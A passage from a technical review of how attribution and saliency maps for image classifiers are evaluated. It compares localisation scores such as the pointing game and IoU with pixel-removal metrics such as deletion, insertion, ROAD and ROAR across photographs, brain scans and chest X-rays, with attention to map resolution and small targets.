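*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, tests gradients at the pixels on images in which the evidence is known. Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square pattern of lines. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the pattern to zero almost never changed their answers.

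The gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 nevertheless highlighted the pattern too. The three researchers suspected that this happened because other images had their digit in that place, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. The accuracy of these networks fell to about 55% when the digit appeared at the bottom, so they had learned to use only the top of the image.

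Their theorem uses a simplified dataset in which each input is a row of $d$ blocks. In each input, one randomly chosen block from the first half carries the signal, and the second half never carries any. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero throughout the second. The gradient therefore separates the blocks that can carry the signal from those that never do, but does not show which block carried it in a given input.

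Multiplying by the input would solve the problem in the noise-free version of this dataset, where blocks without the signal are empty, but real backgrounds are not empty. On BlockMNIST, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked both the pattern and the digit. Adversarially trained networks did not show the leakage with any of these methods.

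This limits how much smoothing can help. Smoothing removes noise that averages out to zero, but leaked attribution appears in a consistent place, so a wider filter only blurs it. The experiment does not show whether maps from deep layers would do better, because Shah and colleagues did not compute maps at different depths.

BlockMNIST also has a weaker kind of ground truth than DiFull. The pattern contains no information about the class, but it is still connected to the output, so blanking it can change the class score without changing the answer. Occlusion marked the pattern, which suggests that blanking it did change the score. A method that credits the pattern is therefore not clearly wrong. In DiFull, a method that credits the disconnected photographs is clearly wrong, because they cannot change the score.

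### A perfect score from an empty map

DiFull has a different weakness, which is that it can give a perfect score to a map that contains nothing about the photograph. At the last layer of a ResNet, all connected cells of a channel share one gradient, so the plain gradient map on DiFull is flat over the correct photograph and zero over the other three. On GridPG, where all four photographs have a connection, the map is flat over all of them and scores exactly 0.25.

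Rao and colleagues call good localisation on DiFull a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good attribution method, so the test can prove a method wrong, as it does with Grad-CAM, but not right. It also can't rank layer depths for methods such as input times gradient, which pass at every layer because the gradient with respect to a disconnected region is zero.

GridPG can rank depths, but it too only adds up the attributions within each photograph. Shuffling the map's pixels within the correct photograph would change neither score. Fine detail, such as the outline of an eye or the edge of a wing, is the main reason for computing a map near the input, but it has no effect on the result.

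## How well maps from different depths locate objects and lesions

Fine detail matters most when the target is small. A tumour that covers 3% of a scan may lie within one or two cells of a deep layer, so a coarse map can miss it even if every cell's score is right. Researchers can measure the benefit of a finer map on images with hand-outlined objects, but not on grids of whole photographs.

### How many cells a target fills

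A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image fills about $n = \rho N$ cells of a grid with $N$ cells. A target covering 3% of the image therefore fills about 1.5 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, 5.9 on a 14 × 14 grid and 23.5 on a 28 × 28 grid.

The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the annotated object. That point is always the centre of a cell, so a map can score a hit only if the target contains a cell centre. A randomly placed target with the area of $n$ cells contains $n$ centres on average, so if $n$ is below 1, at most a fraction $n$ of such targets contain a centre. A square target half a cell wide has $n = 0.25$, so three out of four such targets contain no centre and no method can hit them.

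The rule of thumb from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues of about four cells per target leaves a margin for error. A square target one cell wide usually contains the centre of only one cell, so the peak has to fall in that cell to count as a hit. A target two cells wide and two cells high contains four centres, so the peak can be one cell off and still count.

### Testing the four-cell estimate

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the estimate on 1,401 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and 859 brain scans from BRISC 2025. The boxes around objects in the photographs cover 44.4% of the image on average, while the tumours in the scans, which are outlined pixel by pixel, cover 3.29%. Each collection had a classifier based on a different size of EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The last grid has 7 × 7 cells for the photographs and 8 × 8 for the scans. The classifier for the scans identified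 the tumour type, or the absence of a tumour, with 97.9% accuracy.

They computed maps from the deepest layer alone and then added a finer layer, with 28 × 28 cells for the photographs and 30 × 30 for the brain scans. They had chosen these layers using separate images. Their own method keeps only the strongest components of the gradient. The table compares its pointing-game accuracy on the brain scans with that of two older methods.

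| | Gliomas | Meningiomas | Pituitary tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Cells at the deepest layer | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Cells at the finer layer | 34.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Grad-CAM, deepest layer | 9.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| HiResCAM, deepest layer | 12.2% | 55.7% | 5.7% |
| Their method, deepest layer | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
| Their method, both layers | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

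Pituitary tumours fill less than one cell of the deepest layer, and every single-layer method did badly on them. A point chosen at random would hit one of these tumours about 1.4% of the time, and Grad-CAM did no better. The best single-layer method, LayerCAM, reached 12.3%.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say the number of grid cells per tumour predicted this failure, but it explains only part of it. With 0.9 cells per tumour on average, up to 90% of the tumours could have contained a cell's centre. Most of the misses must therefore be peaks in the wrong cell. Such errors matter more when the target is small, but the grid did not make them unavoidable.

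Adding the finer layer nearly quadrupled the accuracy on pituitary tumours. The paper describes the gain on the other two types as smaller. Their relative gains were smaller, but meningiomas gained more in absolute terms, at 21.7 percentage points compared with 20.4 for pituitary tumours.

On the photographs, the gain from the finer layer fell from 21.4 points for objects that cover less than 5% of the image to 1.0 point for those that cover more than 35%. The cell count predicts this pattern, but large objects also leave little room for improvement. The largest group covers 64% of the image on average, so even a random point would usually hit the object. The gain also depends on the method, since the same fusion lowered accuracy on the brain scans for a method with one weight per channel.

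Two other scores are more informative because the finer layer could make them worse: the share of the map that falls on the object, and the overlap between the object and the brightest part of the map. Over all photographs, adding the finer layer lowered the share by 0.5 percentage points and the overlap by 2.9. For objects below 10% of the image, it raised them by 0.5 and 1.5 points. The effect went from positive to negative where a group's average object covered between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 to 4.5 cells, which agrees well with the estimate of four.

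The brain scans fit a four-cell threshold less well. The finer layer raised the share for tumours below 5% of the image, which fill about 1.2 cells on average, but slightly lowered it over all tumours, which average 2.1 cells. If the finer layer always helped below about four cells, it should have helped at 2.1. The changes in this score are small in both collections, so four cells is better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold.

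The number of cells a lesion fills sets an upper limit on what a map can resolve, but it poorly predicts how accurate the map will be. Gliomas fill nearly as many cells as meningiomas, yet the single-layer map hit them only 14.6% of the time, against 53.4% for meningiomas. In the finer layer, gliomas fill almost 35 cells, and accuracy still reached only 23.6%.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the classifier uses different evidence for the two tumor types. Meningiomas have sharp edges and a fairly uniform appearance, so the useful evidence is probably inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, and the classifier may use this swelling even though it is outside the outline. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

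### One layer at a time

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the pointing game at several depths of ResNet50 and VGG16, using 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They also reported results on a harder subset, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6% on all photographs and 42.4% on the harder subset. The table shows the best single layer for several methods on ResNet50, whose fifth stage is the last.

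| Method | Best stage | All photographs | Harder photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fifth | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Input times gradient | Fifth | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| Excitation Backprop | Fifth | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| NormGrad | Fourth | 84.6% | 72.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fourth | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| Gradient | Third | 83.9% | 70.3% |

Grad-CAM was as good as any other method in the table at the last layer. At every other layer it was worse than the others and usually scored below the centre rule. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen the same decline in example images and attributed it to the shallow layers' smaller receptive fields and local features. Comparison with the other methods shows that much of the loss comes from averaging the gradients.

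The plain gradient did best at a middle layer of a ResNet because its map at the end of the network is flat and has no meaningful peak. In VGG16, which has no global average pooling, the gradient did best at the last convolutional layer on the full set of photographs.

Computing the map at the pixels was rarely the best choice. The one exception in Rebuffi and colleagues' results was Guided Backpropagation on VGG16, although they write that there were none. Its accuracy of 75.8% was the lowest that any method reached on that network, so the exception is weak evidence for computing maps at the pixels. Combining layers sometimes beat the best single layer by a few points.

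If small objects need finer grids, the best layer should be closer to the input on the harder photographs. The best layer changed in only two of the 18 combinations of method and network, moving towards the input in one and towards the output in the other. But this test is poorly suited to detecting the effect. An object that covers a quarter of the image fills about 12 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, and Rebuffi and colleagues also counted a peak within 15 pixels of the object as a hit. On an image 224 pixels wide, the centres of the deepest layer's cells are 32 pixels apart, so even a single-pixel target placed at random would be within 15 pixels of a centre 69% of the time.

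Noise also hurts fine maps in the pointing game, because the result depends on a single position. Suppose an object covers 3% of a 224 × 224 map, the noise at each pixel is independent with standard deviation 1, and pixels on the object have an extra 0.5. The highest pixel then lies on the object only about one time in five, because some of the roughly 49,000 background pixels reach extreme values by chance. Averaging the map in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels makes the noise eight times smaller, and if the object fills whole blocks, the highest block is almost always on it. The object still covers more than 23 cells of the resulting 28 × 28 grid. A moderately fine map can therefore beat both a pixel map and a very coarse one.

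Depth can also matter when the resolution stays the same. *MalariAI* (2026) applies Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to 64 × 64 pixel crops of blood cells. At the usual last layer, 83% of the map fell inside the box around the cell, no more than expected from the box's size. Of four earlier layers, only one clearly beat chance. It had a 4 × 4 grid, but the layer just before it had a grid of the same size and did not clearly beat chance. Picking the best of several layers somewhat overstates its performance, but the comparison suggests that a layer needs sufficiently developed features as well as a fine enough grid.

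The choice of method can matter as much as depth. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) applied LayerCAM and HiResCAM to the same final block of a detector of harbour seals in aerial photographs. The map's peak fell inside the annotated box for 94.7% of 132 boxes with LayerCAM and 69.7% with HiResCAM. LayerCAM also beat HiResCAM at the deepest layer on the brain scans, with 30.7% against 25.4%, but HiResCAM led on the PASCAL VOC photographs, with 91.4% against 84.8%.

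### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Small targets are common in medicine. *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020) pointed out that the smallest kind of finding in one chest X-ray collection was too small for a typical classifier's last grid to resolve.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in 668 test X-rays. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and their agreement with the first two served as the human benchmark. The classifiers were groups of networks whose maps the researchers averaged. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally located findings best, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing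 game was 29.4% lower.

The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Across all findings, both scores were higher for larger findings and lower for more elongated or irregular ones. The classifier recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, but the peak of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis, both changes in the lung tissue.

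Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid causes the poor localization. Grad-CAM produced 14 × 14 maps, which they enlarged to the size of the original X-rays, usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell then covers about 143 pixels in each direction, so a thin tube or small nodule takes up only part of a cell.

Their comparison with finer methods does not settle this. Before measuring overlap, they blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation with filters 50 to 100 pixels wide, which removed much of the detail that might have helped. They left the maps unblurred for the hit rate, reasoning that noise doesn't matter when only the highest pixel counts, but noise can easily change which pixel is highest. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, avoids this problem by smoothing each map over 1 mm before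 looking for the peak. It also accepts a peak within 5 mm of the lesion, which is reasonable for Grad-CAM cells about 6 mm wide.

Scores are lower on small lesions partly because of the map's grid, but also because small lesions are harder to find. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* found that the classifiers themselves missed small tumours more often than large ones. Saporta and colleagues limited this problem by measuring the effect of size only where the classifier had correctly detected the finding. But small lesions are difficult even for models built to locate them. In *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026), every model tested on CT scans located small lesions far less accurately than large ones, and none relied on attribution maps.

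*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used the same annotated X-rays to test a network that makes its own map. The network cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so each patch's score is an exact part of the answer. The table compares the hit rates of these patch scores, Grad-CAM on an ordinary network, and the radiologists in the study by Saporta and colleagues.

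| Finding | Grad-CAM | Patch scores | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Medical devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

The patch scores did much better on lung lesions, collapsed lungs and devices, although the first two results are very uncertain because few test images show these findings. Size alone does not explain which targets the maps miss, since both kinds of map usually missed the enlarged heart, one of the larger targets in a chest X-ray. Wienholt and colleagues explain that radiologists outline the whole heart, while maps typically mark only the parts of its edge that help the classifier most.

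### Overlap scores and broad maps

In the same study, the best method depended on the metric. Grad-CAM++ had the best overlap for findings that the classifier correctly detected, at 0.238 compared with 0.164 for the patch scores. But its hit rate over all findings was 0.325, well below the patch scores' 0.485.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). The researcher keeps every pixel above a threshold, often half the map's maximum, and divides the area that this region shares with the object by the area that the two cover together. A map that marks a compact area $a$ entirely inside an object of area $\rho$ scores $a/\rho$, with both areas as fractions of the image. A uniform map marks the whole image and scores $\rho$. The uniform map therefore wins whenever

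$$\rho > \frac{a}{\rho}, \qquad \text{that is, whenever } a < \rho^2 .$$

IoU is biased towards broad maps when objects are large, even if a compact map lies entirely on the object. Objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs cover 44.4% of the image on average. For an object of that size, a compact map has to mark at least 19.7% of the image to match the IoU of an uninformative map that marks the whole image. For an object that covers 4%, it has to mark only 0.16%.

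Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results on PASCAL VOC show the effect. Concentration is again the share of the map that falls on the object divided by the share of the image the object covers, so a uniform map scores 1.

| Method, deepest layer | Concentration | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 1.72 | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| HiResCAM | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
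| Grad-CAM++ | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| LayerCAM | 1.37 | 84.8% | 39.8% |

The more concentrated maps have lower IoU, with only the last two methods out of order. This bias disappears for small objects. Among objects that cover less than 10% of the image, the two-layer version of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method scored highest with 33.3%, followed by HiResCAM with 32.6%. But this ranking depends on the threshold: when they kept only pixels above 70% of the maximum, the two-layer map fell to 20.8% and LayerCAM led with 32.7%.

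Scores also depend on how people draw the outlines. *Look at What Matters* (2026) tests maps of tiny lesions in retinal photographs and enlarges the outlines while leaving the maps unchanged. The scores of concentrated maps were more sensitive to this, because the larger outlines included areas that those maps did not mark. An annotator who draws generous outlines can therefore unknowingly favour a broad map.

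Dividing by the object's area, as the concentration score does, corrects for chance but makes the highest possible score larger for smaller objects. A map that lies entirely on an object covering a fraction $\rho$ of the image scores $1/\rho$, which is about 2.25 for an object that covers 44.4% of the image and 30 for a tumour that covers 3.29%. In the PASCAL VOC photographs, the two-layer maps scored 6.22 for the smallest objects and 1.34 for the largest. Only about 15% of the map fell on the smallest objects, against roughly 86% on the largest, so the higher score does not show that the maps located small objects better. The mammogram audit uses a similar score, whose maximum also rises as lesions shrink, and adjusts its comparisons for lesion area.

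These scores are safest for comparing maps of the same images. Differences in score between large and small targets, or between image collections, partly reflect how the score is calculated.

### When a correct map gets a low score

Every localisation score rests on the assumption that the classifier's evidence lies inside the outline. Suppose a classifier takes 60% of its evidence for a glioma from the tumour and 40% from the swelling around it. An accurate map puts 60% of its total on the tumour, but it scores lower than a map that puts 100% there by tracing the tumour regardless of what the classifier used.

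Wienholt and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, similar to the tumour X-rays with a small cross, in which a classifier recognises fractures only by a letter R in the image. A correct map would mark the letter and never a fracture, so it would score lower than a method that marked bones at random and sometimes hit a fracture.

Real classifiers take shortcuts too. In one X-ray from Wienholt and colleagues, the networks wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four kinds of map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The maps revealed the likely cause of the error, but they would have fallen outside any outline of a collapsed lung. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites earlier work on a widely used set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside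 the tumour. Localisation scores on such scans, whether high or low, would not prove whether a map is faithful.

Attribution scores can be faithful, in the sense that they add up to a network's output, without agreeing with a radiologist. The patch network's scores add up exactly, but its highest-scoring patch lay on the outlined finding less than half the time. Patches 64 pixels wide are too coarse for some small findings, but that cannot explain the hit rate of 0.269 for enlarged hearts.

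Saporta and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own results. A low score could mean that the classifier used the wrong part of the image and the map showed this correctly, that the classifier used the right part and the map was wrong, or that both were wrong. The outlines alone are not enough to tell which happened. The second case is the most worrying for a hospital, because a bad map might lead doctors to reject a sound classifier.

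## Pixel-removal tests and their preference for coarse or fine maps

Pixel-removal tests hide the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. They do not need object outlines, so a correct map can do well even when the classifier used something outside the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko argued in *RISE* (2018) that a metric based on human judgement cannot show whether an explanation has found the true cause of a decision. But removal tests can be misleading when maps differ in resolution, because they hide one solid region for a coarse map and many small ones for a fine map, and the shape of the hidden regions can itself change the class score.

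### Five removal metrics

The deletion test, which was also used to score the filtered gradient maps, blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of class probability. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.23. A smaller area is better, because removing pixels that the model relied on should lower the probability. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests use only the order of the scores.

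If missing pixels are filled in the same way, insertion produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, but in reverse order. Insertion minus deletion therefore compares the effect of removing supposedly unimportant pixels with that of removing supposedly important ones.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, makes the same comparison with a more careful filling. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, fill each hole with a blend of the surrounding pixels plus some noise. In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues use, the score is

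$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k} \Big[ y(\text{lowest } k \text{ removed}) - y(\text{highest } k \text{ removed}) \Big],$$

where $k$ is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and $y$ is the class probability. The blended filling is there because a hole of one fixed colour can give the class away by its shape, as a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. When Rong and colleagues trained a network on the bare masks, with no pixel values at all, the masks turned out to contain almost as much information about the class as the filled images. A fine map that traces outlines probably leaks more in this way than a round blob does.

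Average Drop keeps what the map marks instead of removing it. It multiplies the image $X$ by the map $M$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures the share of the class probability that disappears:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; y(X) - y(X \odot M)\big)}{y(X)}.$$

A low value suggests that the marked regions were enough for the decision. A map of all ones keeps the whole image and gets a perfect 0. Domeniconi and colleagues put the probability of the masked image in the denominator, presumably by mistake, since the result could then exceed 1.

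MuFidelity uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It blanks many random sets of pixels, each 20% of the image in a typical setting, and computes the correlation

$$\text{corr}_u\Big(\sum_{i \in u} M_i,\;\; y(X) - y(X \text{ without } u)\Big)$$

over the sets $u$. If the map is right, the sets with the highest total score should cost the most probability.

All five metrics are proxies for faithfulness, based on the assumption that hiding a region has the same effect as removing it. But the network was not trained on images with such holes, so the holes themselves may cause part of the drop in the score.

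### Random maps with different textures

Maps that contain no information about the network show how much texture matters. Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 random maps, each consisting of one soft blob in a random place, and another 1,000 with the blob's pixels scattered across the image. The table compares both kinds with the plain gradient.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | MuFidelity |
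|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scatter | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

In the deletion test, random speckle scores almost as well as the gradient and far better than a random blob. A blob often misses the object, while speckle slightly damages every part of the picture and makes it unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this effect of speckle pixel isolation and uses random removal as a control for it.

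Muzellec and colleagues concluded that insertion minus deletion has no apparent bias, but texture alone changes the score by 0.059, about as much as their low-pass filter gained for input times gradient. The score favours scattered maps, while the filter makes maps smoother. If the bias carries over to real maps, their gains came in spite of it, which makes their result stronger.

MuFidelity is more than twice as high for the scattered map as for the blob, which is consistent with Muzellec and colleagues' description of the metric as biased towards fine maps. Both values are oddly high, since attribution scores unrelated to the network should have a correlation near zero with the drop in probability. This may be because the random sets hid different numbers of pixels. Hiding more pixels lowers the probability more, and a larger set also contains more of a scattered map's total attribution,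 whereas it can easily miss a blob.

Fine gradient maps may have another advantage in deletion tests. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the class score initially fell fastest when pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, but then it levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network. If so, the early fall partly reflects how easily the network is fooled rather than how well the map locates the evidence.

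### Retraining reverses the preference

In the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), testers retrain the network on the damaged images so that missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar input. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as a better result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species, randomly removing either scattered pixels or a single rectangle.

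| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The solid region now scores much higher. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a retrained network can recognise most birds from every tenth pixel, but it cannot recover a head that is completely removed.

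Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps slightly. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM was the exception, since its maps are already coarse. Across attribution methods, map smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

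The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias than the blurring results because it had no information to uncover. A blurred map may do better on the test because it ranks the regions better. Averaging can make the information in a noisy map easier to use without adding any, as it did for Integrated Gradients on the grids of four photographs.

A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it measures what the data contain about the class more directly than what the original network used. Suppose an image has two pixels and the first determines the class. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score for any network, including one that relies on the second. Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a map with no information about the model can score higher than one that has some.

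### Patch size and filling

Whether removing small or large patches harms a network's prediction more depends on what replaces them. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the removal steps. A high average means that the removals did little harm to the prediction. With simple fillings, such as a flat average colour or pieces of another photograph, the average was higher for a few large patches than for many small ones. With fillings computed from the surrounding pixels, it was higher for small patches, since small gaps are easier to repair.

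This probably explains why the two random tests disagree. Muzellec and colleagues used a fixed filling and an unchanged network, and speckle did the most damage. The other test used retraining, which has an effect like good repair, so speckle did the least damage there.

The results also depend on the network. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet50, a standard one and one trained with many kinds of artificial image distortion. The second confidently recognised photographs in which most patches were a flat colour, and the standard one did not. Across their experiments, the average probability changed by 0.188 with the choice of filling, 0.074 with the number of patches, 0.055 with the network and 0.037 with the shape of the patches.

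These choices change which attribution method ranks best. Blücher and colleagues ran 40 versions of the test on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fillings, four patch counts from 25 to 5,000 and the two networks. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most important patches first and 23 when they removed the least important first. With the most important patches removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked above relevance propagation and the plain gradient when pieces of training photographs filled the gaps, but below both when a diffusion model filled them. Removing the least important patches first reversed both results. With the least reliable fillings, a random order scored better than established methods.

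Subtracting one removal order from the other helps a great deal. Let $R$ be the area under the curve for a random order, $D$ the area with the most important patches removed first and $I$ the area with the least important removed first. A method's gain over chance is $R - D$ in one test and $I - R$ in the other, and

$$(R - D) + (I - R) = I - D,$$

so the random baseline, which carries much of the effect of the filling, cancels. The number of rankings fell to 7, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The variance of the score for relevance propagation across the 40 versions fell from more than 0.01 in either one-sided test to 0.0005.

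Insertion minus deletion and ROAD use the same subtraction, which is a good reason to prefer them to either half alone. But Blücher and colleagues averaged each map within patches before ranking the patches, so the removed regions had the same shapes for every method. They also included no maps from deep layers in these 40 versions. Their result therefore does not show that the subtraction is fair when comparing a raw pixel map with an enlarged 7 × 7 map.

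### One method at several grid sizes

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) came closer to isolating resolution. Its method hides random combinations of patches and measures how strongly the network's output depends on each patch, and it can use any grid. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, going from a 6 × 6 to a 10 × 10 grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. They reason that deletion removes the key region quickly when the map is sharp, while insertion restores useful surroundings along with that region when the map is spread out.

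If that is right, insertion and deletion favor different resolutions. The two effects do not cancel, since insertion minus deletion falls from 0.305 to 0.250 on the finer grid. Part of this drop may still come from a less accurate map, because a finer grid has more patches to estimate, which makes each patch's score noisier unless the number of trials also grows.

The same split appears between pixel maps and last-layer maps. For EfficientNet, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the 12 entries Novello and colleagues compared, 0.078 against 0.112 for Grad-CAM++. Its insertion score was worse than Grad-CAM++'s, 0.248 against 0.316. Someone who reported only one metric could therefore call either map more faithful, depending on the metric they chose.

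Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues gave deletion less weight than insertion, based on their brain scans.

### Better peaks and worse deletion on brain scans

When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a finer layer to their brain-scan maps, the highest point fell on the tumour 43.3% of the time instead of 25.8%, but the deletion score got worse. They measured both removal scores on 180 brain scans and 180 everyday photographs.

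| Map | Scans, deletion | Scans, insertion | Photographs, deletion | Photographs, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, both layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| Their method, deepest layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM, deepest layer | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| Grad-CAM, deepest layer | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |

They attribute the penalty to texture, because a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which they think damages a scan less coherently than one solid hole does. They add that the penalty appears only on the brain scans, where deletion is least reliable because scans with replaced tissue lie far outside the training data. The two-layer map had no such penalty on the photographs.

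The explanation is possible but not well supported. In the random-map test, scattered pixels improved deletion scores rather than worsening them, although the network and images were different. The holes in the scans are also less scattered than the explanation implies, because the finer layer has 30 × 30 cells on an image 240 pixels wide, so its enlarged details are at least about eight pixels across.

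Another explanation is that the two-layer map really ranks the classifier's evidence less well. The finer layer contributes half of the fused map on the scans but only a third on the photographs, so any unreliable scores in it would do more harm on the scans. The two-layer map could put its peak on the tumour more often and still rank the evidence less well, because the classifier may use tissue around the tumour. Its insertion-minus-deletion score on the scans is also lower, at 0.337 against 0.391 for the deepest layer alone.

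To separate the two explanations, one could shift each map to a random position on the same scan and repeat the deletion test. The shift would keep the map's texture but destroy its relation to the evidence. If the shifted two-layer maps still scored about 0.06 worse than the shifted single-layer maps, texture would be the likely cause.

### Trivial maps and shapes with known answers

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, using three kinds of map that explain nothing. The first had a random score at every pixel. The second had a score of 1 at every pixel except one, which had 0. The third had a score of 0.5 at every pixel except two, one with 0 and the other with 1.

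The map of halves fooled Average Drop, with results comparable to those of real methods. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, and networks still recognise dark photographs. It also fooled ADCC, a combined metric that was meant to catch such tricks. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{AD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

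Complexity is the average score in the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first. For the map of halves, complexity is 0.5, and coherency is 1 if the two odd pixels stay in place. With an Average Drop of 0.1, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, a score that suggests a good explanation. The map of ones has an ADCC near 0 because its complexity is almost 1.

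All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD, so Domeniconi and colleagues replaced 1 − AD with ROAD and called the resulting metric ARCC. If ROAD is 0.02 for the map of halves, ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 50) ≈ 0.06.

Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the scale of a map's scores as well as their order. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which raises low scores but keeps their order, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They count this sensitivity as an advantage because it penalises maps that are too broad. But squaring a map lowers every score between 0 and 1, which improves the complexity term without adding information about the network. The same caution applies to RefineCAM, their method for combining layers, because it multiplies maps together and they judge it by ARCC.

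Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset to check the metrics against known answers. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, with random colour, size and position. The backgrounds came from the crowded scenes of the *Where's Waldo?* books and had the same distribution for all six classes, so they could not help a network tell the classes apart. Networks reached about 99% accuracy. The known answer for each image is the set of pixels in the shape, and the quality of a map is its cosine similarity to that answer. They computed maps with ten attribution methods and measured how well each metric's scores correlated with this quality.

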